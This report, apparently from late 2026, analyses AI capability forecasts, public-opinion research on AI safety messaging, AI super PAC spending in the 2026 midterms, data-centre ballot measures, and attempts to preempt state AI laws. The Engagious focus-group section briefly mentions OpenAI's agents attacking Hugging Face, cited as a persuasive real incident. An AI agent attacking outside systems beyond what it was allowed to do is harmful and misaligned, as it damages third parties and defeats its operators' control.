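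The doubts about AI progress in late 2025 look less justified now. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

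| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
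| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an interest in finding that others were too cautious. But he also reports his own mistakes, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that difficulty by the end of 2027. Most of his questions are about test scores and revenue, which are easier to measure than usefulness or danger.

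In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of safety advocates, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, group members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a year's worth of predicted progress takes 16 months. The group expected progress too early, but its error was much smaller than that of the critics who had called it alarmist and expected progress too late. Other advocates could also make exact predictions and publish the grades.

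Sceptics' forecasts can also be checked against what happened. Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu checked Meta's accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found that its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 to $201 billion. Someone who stops listening to safety advocates because of GPT-2 should treat Zitron's forecasts the same way.

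Todd's results are evidence that AI is becoming more capable faster than people expected, which weakens the argument that safety rules can wait because dangerous AI is decades away. They don't show that people will lose control of more capable systems or that the other predicted harms will occur. Better models might also be easier to control, or society might adapt to them in ways forecasters overlook. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

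In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading scans, but radiologists kept their jobs and used it to work faster. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) uses Hinton's admission of this mistake against "doomerism" in general. The mistake is a good reason to be sceptical of Hinton's predictions about how quickly AI will replace workers, but it has much less bearing on whether a new model could help someone break into a bank's computers, which a tester can find out by trying.

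## Does the obstruction charge persuade the public and voters?

President Trump published his "hoax" posts about AI seven weeks before the midterm elections, so he presumably hoped voters would agree with him. In surveys and experiments, most people prefer safety to faster innovation when they have to choose. It is much less clear that this preference decides how they vote.

### A choice between safety and innovation

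The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare pairs of imaginary options whose features the researchers vary at random. Because chance decides which features appear together, the researchers can tell how much each one affects people's choices. The options here were proposals for regulating AI, and each had three features:

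| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. These averages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the other pairs, participants must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%. The other two features had only about a quarter as much effect as purpose.

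The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was so small that it might have been due to chance. It differed little between left-leaning and right-leaning participants, which fits poorly with critics' association of AI safety with the "woke left". About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

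People with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job favoured safety less than people with none of these, by 8.5 percentage points. Most legislators belong to the first group, so they may find the obstruction charge more convincing than the public does. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

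The experiment has a larger limitation as evidence about the obstruction charge. Both options were forms of regulation, and neither was described as having drawbacks. Participants could choose safety without considering whether it would delay a medicine or help China, as opponents say it would. The wording also presupposed that AI causes harms, and none of the questions was about testing frontier models.

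### Do extinction warnings distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

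In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed some of these ratings.

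| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | Third | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Third | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
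| The impact of present harms | Second | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly not |
| The impact of present harms | Third | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

The correction is necessary because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, about three would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result here that supports the distraction theory. It just missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. If extinction warnings distract readers from present harms, the effect is probably small.

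The experiments measured what individuals thought shortly after reading a few headlines. Warnings of extinction could still draw legislators' limited time and foundations' limited money away from present harms, even if no reader becomes less worried about those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats whether this happens as an open question.

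Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and less likely to do so. A campaigner who leads with extinction therefore leads with a danger that the public finds less believable than AI's present harms.

### From worry to action

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to test which harms from AI make people willing to act. The 3,467 British adults in the trial read about different harms, and the lab scored each harm on an index of how well it mobilised people. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

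*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. These results match the other study's on extinction but not on jobs. The two studies used different messages and participants, so the order of the other harms may depend on such details. Extinction's low ranking looks more reliable because both studies found it.

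Signing a petition during a survey takes little effort. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, Social Change Lab warned that messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilise people elsewhere. The lab wanted to produce evidence that safety campaigners could use, but its result was unfavourable to those who campaign about extinction.

These findings may explain why opponents like the word "doomer". It links a bill about testing or incident reporting to extinction, the argument that persuades people least, even if the bill's sponsors never mentioned extinction. But none of these experiments tested the "doomer" label or the obstruction charge. A poor response to a message about extinction doesn't prove that an insult referring to extinction would reduce support for a bill.

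### How people respond to the case against rules

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing the opponents' case in July and August 2026. It played scripts about AI to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One script argued for safety rules, and another made optimistic predictions about AI.

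Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the optimistic script did badly with participants, who disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy and doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem. They supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they preferred specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, to "more regulation" in general.

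The first safety script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. It was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Participants tended to see the warnings as conjecture or fearmongering, an objection close to the obstruction charge. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and it made the later dangers seem much more plausible to them. An actual incident was evidently more persuasive than a famous person's opinion, and it is harder to dismiss by attacking somebody's motives.

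Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments. The firm was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so its script against them was probably weaker than one a lobbyist trying to defeat them would have written.

In Britain, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026), who work for the consultancy Teneo, looked for arguments that do help the industry. *Persuasion with Precision* reports a randomised test they ran as part of a survey of 2,004 adults. Only one pro-AI argument measurably changed opinion. The promise that AI would improve public services, for instance by shortening hospital waiting times, raised support for AI from 45% to 56%. Grander promises had less effect. This suggests that claiming a safety rule would make patients wait longer could be more effective against the rule than a speech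 about civilisation. But the test measured support for AI, and people can want AI in hospitals and still want companies to test it.

Researchers could test the obstruction charge directly at little cost. They could describe the same AI testing bill to everyone, then tell one random group that critics call it a "doomer bill", tell another that the bill would delay new models by two months, and tell a third nothing more. If the label reduced support as much as the warning about delay, that would show that dismissal works on the public. A fourth group could read the label along with a reply from the bill's sponsor, since voters in a real campaign often hear both sides.

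### Support and salience

Polls find broad support for AI rules, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation". On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.40 in the United States and 5.54 in Britain. The statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no specific rule or drawback.

Gallup reported in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Because Gallup asked about slower development, this is better evidence about the obstruction charge than polls that leave it out. However, the question combined AI safety with data security, and some people may have been thinking mainly about data security. Gallup also didn't specify how long the delay would be.

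In October 2026, after Trump's "hoax" posts, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A construction ban restricts AI companies much more than a disclosure law does, so the charge of obstruction evidently doesn't put everyone off supporting restrictions. But people can want the ban because of electricity bills and have no opinion on whether AI is dangerous. A single poll also can't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind, because that would require asking the same question before and after them.

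None of these questions measured salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Suppose 70 out of 100 voters support a testing law and 30 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the law gains 1.4 votes and loses 3, so the candidate would do better to oppose the law even though most voters want it.

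*UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, finds overwhelming support for more active regulation. It also says that views on AI are increasingly shaping how people vote, though people are not always good at explaining their own votes. In the United States, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) said in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

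Protests and petitions suggest that some AI issues are more salient than others. PauseAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing is much easier than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the petition drew a striking amount of interest for a single building.

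### Two networks and one primary

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, tried to make AI matter in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group's largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

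Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to a related non-profit (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That condition doesn't entirely separate the company from the campaign, since a donation for public education can free other money for elections.

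Both networks have one arm for each party, and both accept some guardrails. They disagree mainly over whether federal law should override state laws. A vote for a candidate whom Leading the Future supported was therefore not a vote against all AI rules, even if the voter knew who paid for the advertisements.

The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

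Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say that it had beaten its target, but the result is poor evidence that voters rejected safety rules. It isn't strong evidence that they cared about them either, because Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money for him as against him.

### What the spending totals include

News reports gave very different figures for the industry's spending on the elections. Some totals included cryptocurrency companies, which had their own super PACs and aims. Others counted money that the groups had raised but not yet spent. Molly White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) gives the largest spending total, and her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) separates out crypto's share. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *I built a nonpartisan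 tracker for AI PAC spending* give figures for money raised.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| $170 million | Spending by crypto super PACs alone | White |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First on primaries | Sledge |
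| About $185 million | Money put into AI political committees by May, spent or not | *I built a nonpartisan tracker* |
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |

The first three figures are consistent, since $170 million from crypto and $79 million from AI add up to about $250 million. The AI total is larger than Sledge's because it includes the general election and smaller groups.

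The amounts raised are harder to match with the amounts spent. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, so unspent cash doesn't explain the whole difference. Some of the money went to races outside Congress, including to a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Innovation Council Action, another group opposed to regulation, had pledged around $100 million, but the pledge doesn't show how much the group spent.

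### The competitive races

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress. White found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. This was mostly a defeat for crypto. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side, and more than $64 million of that came from crypto groups trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio.

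In the races on White's list where AI groups spent at least $250,000, nearly all the Republicans lost:

| Race | What AI groups spent | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost |
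| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, and $977,000 from another group for his opponent in the primary | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, then $612,000 from a pro-regulation group against her | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |

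In South Carolina the money, $4.8 million according to Stan, came from super PACs linked to Leading the Future. AI was an issue in the race, and Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost, and so did most of those backed by Public First. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing safety rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. A national swing to the Democrats explains the losses more easily than public opinion about AI safety, although a few races can't rule out a small effect.

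The choice of candidates also distorts the results, because super PACs can improve their record by backing people who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He suggests that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, especially since Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but they may also have chosen safe seats as a cheap way to gain allies in Congress.

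Voters often didn't hear the industry's case. In Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, referring only to technology investment that would help "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but his victory is weak evidence about whether Texans regard safety rules as obstruction.

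An advertisement in Kansas came closer to making the obstruction charge. A conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit", which dismissed regulation by attacking the motives of people who wanted it. The Republican the advertisement supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost his seat. White jokes that Kansans weren't buying it, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the race, so many voters may never have seen the advertisement.

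### The data-centre votes

Voters gave their clearest answers about AI on local ballots. Data centres appeared in 41 measures across ten states and lost all but one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell reports that four communities there, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres above 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned them altogether. Illinois had another seven, some of them only advisory.

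These measures were meant to stop construction, so calling them obstructive was accurate, but voters still passed them. This is some evidence that people will accept a delay to AI when they see a good reason for it, and that calling a bill obstruction is not a reliable way to defeat it.

But the reasons had little to do with the safety of AI models. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, describes worries about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. A resident could vote for a ban because of cooling-fan noise and still think fear of AI is a hoax. The towns weren't a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project. The Ohio poll suggests opposition extends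 well beyond those towns, but it doesn't show how many people would also vote for testing or disclosure.

In Texas, Democrats made the issue part of their wider campaign. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a state tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the new governor-elect, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Their positions may have won them votes. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this happened in several important races. But both candidates also ran in a very good year for Democrats, and an argument about tax breaks could have won over voters who never think about AI.

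Researchers could partly separate these causes by comparing each candidate's result with what the district's past votes and the national swing would predict. If candidates who campaigned for AI safety did better than expected in places with no data-centre dispute, the case that safety itself won votes would be much stronger. A field experiment would provide better evidence still. A campaign could send leaflets making the obstruction charge to randomly chosen precincts and compare their results with those of similar precincts that received none.

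A super PAC can also influence regulation without changing any voter's mind. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an observer said before the New York primary that one junior member of Congress would make little difference to AI law, and that the groups mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide that an AI bill wasn't worth the trouble, even if most people in the district would support it. The losses in November may have weakened that threat. White thinks they did so for the crypto industry, whose influence in Congress depends largely on fear.

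## Does dismissing safety proposals weaken other regulation?

Most American AI laws have nothing to do with extinction or runaway models. They deal with matters such as deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. But a legislator who has learned to see a frontier safety bill as obstruction may start to see these laws the same way. The damage could spread by four main routes:

- Opponents of safety rules could write a ban so broad that it blocks unrelated laws.
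- After one bill fails, sponsors could weaken the next one in advance.
- Attacks on the people who test frontier models could make legislators distrust independent auditors in other fields.
- Governments could accept voluntary promises from companies and lose interest in passing laws.

Two laws can fail in the same year for separate reasons. A case therefore supports the claim that dismissing safety proposals weakens other regulation only if the dismissal came first and influenced the people who weakened the other law.

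### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and immigration bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* lists hiring, housing and government benefits among the subjects the provision covered.

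The last of the three terms was the broadest. It covered any calculation based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That would include a program that ranks job applicants, and might include a traditional credit score.

In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) reviewed existing state laws and judged which the ban would block. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

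| State law | What it does | Would the ban have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, and makes them tell employees about it | Likely |
| Utah, SB 149 | Makes businesses disclose some uses of generative AI to consumers | Likely |
| Texas, HB 4 | Lets people see, correct and delete their personal data, and opt out of some profiling | Possibly |
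| Maine, LD 1585 | Restricts facial surveillance by public officials | Possibly |
| New Hampshire, HB 1688 | Forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate or surveil the public | Unlikely |

The uncertain cases depended on an exception for laws of general application. A court might have decided that the Texas law was about privacy and only incidentally about AI, but Haykel thought the ban's plain wording suggested otherwise. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 laws that the ban would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

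This is the clearest example of a measure that also covered unrelated laws, but it is weaker evidence that contempt for safety rules was the cause. The ban would have blocked frontier safety laws too, but its supporters mainly argued that companies couldn't follow dozens of different state laws. That argument applies to a law on hiring software as much as to one on frontier models, and it doesn't require mocking the fear of extinction. Haykel accepts that a single national law could save small companies a lot of money, but he objected that Congress wanted to remove the state laws without replacing them.

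The breadth of the ban also helped defeat it. The Senate's version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the ban would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed. She then helped write the amendment that removed the ban, and the Senate passed that amendment 99 to 1.

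Her Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, said that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", and mentioned robocalls and deepfakes (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The ban threatened popular consumer laws as well as more controversial safety laws, so support for the consumer laws protected the safety laws.

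### Narrower attempts

The White House and the technology companies tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, through the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits the measure's defeat to a coalition that included parents, faith leaders and unions. He and Haykel write for the same group, which helped to fight the measure, so he has a reason to stress the size of the coalition. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, this second failure might do the industry more harm than the first.

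Nine days after Scalise's remark, President Trump acted without Congress by issuing *Executive Order 14365* (2025). The order portrays state AI laws in general as obstruction, describing some as "onerous and excessive" and a threat to innovation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the onerous laws, and made states with laws on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

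The order's exemption for child safety limits only what the administration would ask Congress to override, so the task force could still have sued over a child-safety law. But the task force has limited staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) pointed out that dozens of states have laws on AI-made images of child abuse, and that challenging every state AI law "simply does not scale".

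Later proposals covered fewer kinds of law:

| Attempt | State laws it targeted | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI or automated decisions | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, December 2025 | State AI laws in general | Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Laws that officials considered onerous. The only one it mentioned was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination | The government joined a lawsuit against Colorado, which changed its law before any court ruled |
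| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, on uses of AI that would be legal without AI, and on developers' liability for other people's unlawful acts | It remained a recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Its sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Laws like Colorado's | It was still a proposal |
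| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | A sponsor wanted to let stricter state laws stand |

None of these attempts has become a federal statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to override state law.

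The March framework could have left a gap in regulation. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that the March framework barely covered frontier risks while asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. CSET thought the administration would prefer Congress to ban state action and then pass no rules of its own. The framework protected state laws on child safety but had no explicit exemption for state laws on deepfakes.

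The two House bills took a different approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft left states free to regulate how people use AI. It would still have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Neither law is about catastrophes. Federal rules would also have superseded the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that this turned a minimum standard into a maximum.

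Suppose federal law gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, and a state gives it 24. A federal ceiling would override the state's shorter deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and require changes only in states with longer deadlines or none. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for a floor. Courts would have to decide some awkward cases under a floor, such as a state law that sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents.

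None of the 11 AI bills that passed in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to remain (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Londono points out that a stricter federal law would also have to survive a presidential veto.

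As the proposals became narrower, they posed less danger to laws on privacy, hiring and children. Frontier safety laws became more vulnerable because the proposals no longer threatened more popular rules as well. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if dismissing safety proposals weakened other regulation.

### Colorado's bias law

Colorado is the best example of a state weakening a law against discrimination during the backlash. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination by systems that substantially affect decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and health care. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The federal government intervened, the first time it had joined a case against a state AI law, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

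On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law that takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds that it omits bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that people still can't sue a company that violates their rights, since only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

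Federal pressure didn't start the rewrite, though it may have affected the result. LexBlog notes that Polis had invited changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and that legislators postponed the law in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. Polis had also supported the ten-year federal ban. When the lawsuit arrived, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the old law because legislators were already replacing it.

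Critics of Colorado's bias law said it was unworkable, would stifle innovation and put too much of the burden on small companies. This is the obstruction charge, made directly against a bias law. The Federal Trade Commission instead accused Colorado of coercing companies into changing their models' output to suit the state's "ideological objectives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, likewise separates child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". People who dislike a bias law because they think it is left-wing don't need arguments from the dispute over extinction to oppose it.

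Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) comes closest to supporting an effect on other regulation. It attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, and cites Trump's campaign against state laws and a delay to Europe's AI Act as signs of the same concern. This is a plausible description of the mood, but a shared mood could weaken both bias laws and safety laws without the defeat of one causing the defeat of the other.

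### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers of these systems have to check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these rules were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to wait until technical standards were ready:

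| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest |
| Marking AI-made content so that machines can detect it | August 2026 | February 2027 for systems already on sale |
| Making sure that a company's staff understand AI | February 2025 | Governments would encourage this, and companies would have no general duty |

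The EU's institutions reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, as Goodwin notes.

The Commission had a good practical reason to delay the high-risk rules. A company proves that a system is safe enough largely by following technical standards, and the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. Without standards, a small company might have to pay lawyers to guess what the act required. But the missing standards can't explain dropping the staff-training duty, which didn't need one. Cost is a better explanation. The Commission said the wider package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

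Fear of losing the AI race probably mattered as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be none, but the Commission proposed a pause four months later. The standards had been delayed further in the meantime, so the companies' lobbying wasn't the only cause. Sinha also describes American efforts to use trade policy to make other countries relax their digital rules.

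The European Commission postponed rules on hiring and credit but left in place the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks. If contempt for frontier safety had driven the delay, the Commission should have postponed their duties first. Hype may have made European officials more anxious about every kind of regulation, but this pattern doesn't suggest that damage to safety rules spread to the others.

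An earlier European retreat fits the claim a little better. In February 2025, the week Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in a Paris speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a draft law to help people sue over harm from AI, saying it foresaw no agreement. Officials must have prepared the decision before Vance spoke, although they already knew what the new American government thought of such rules.

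### What California and New York gave up

The weakening is easiest to see in frontier safety law itself. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor introduced SB 53, which left out the earlier bill's ban on dangerous releases. California legislators weakened the new bill further in 2025, removing a summer draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

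| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act with the agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
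| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

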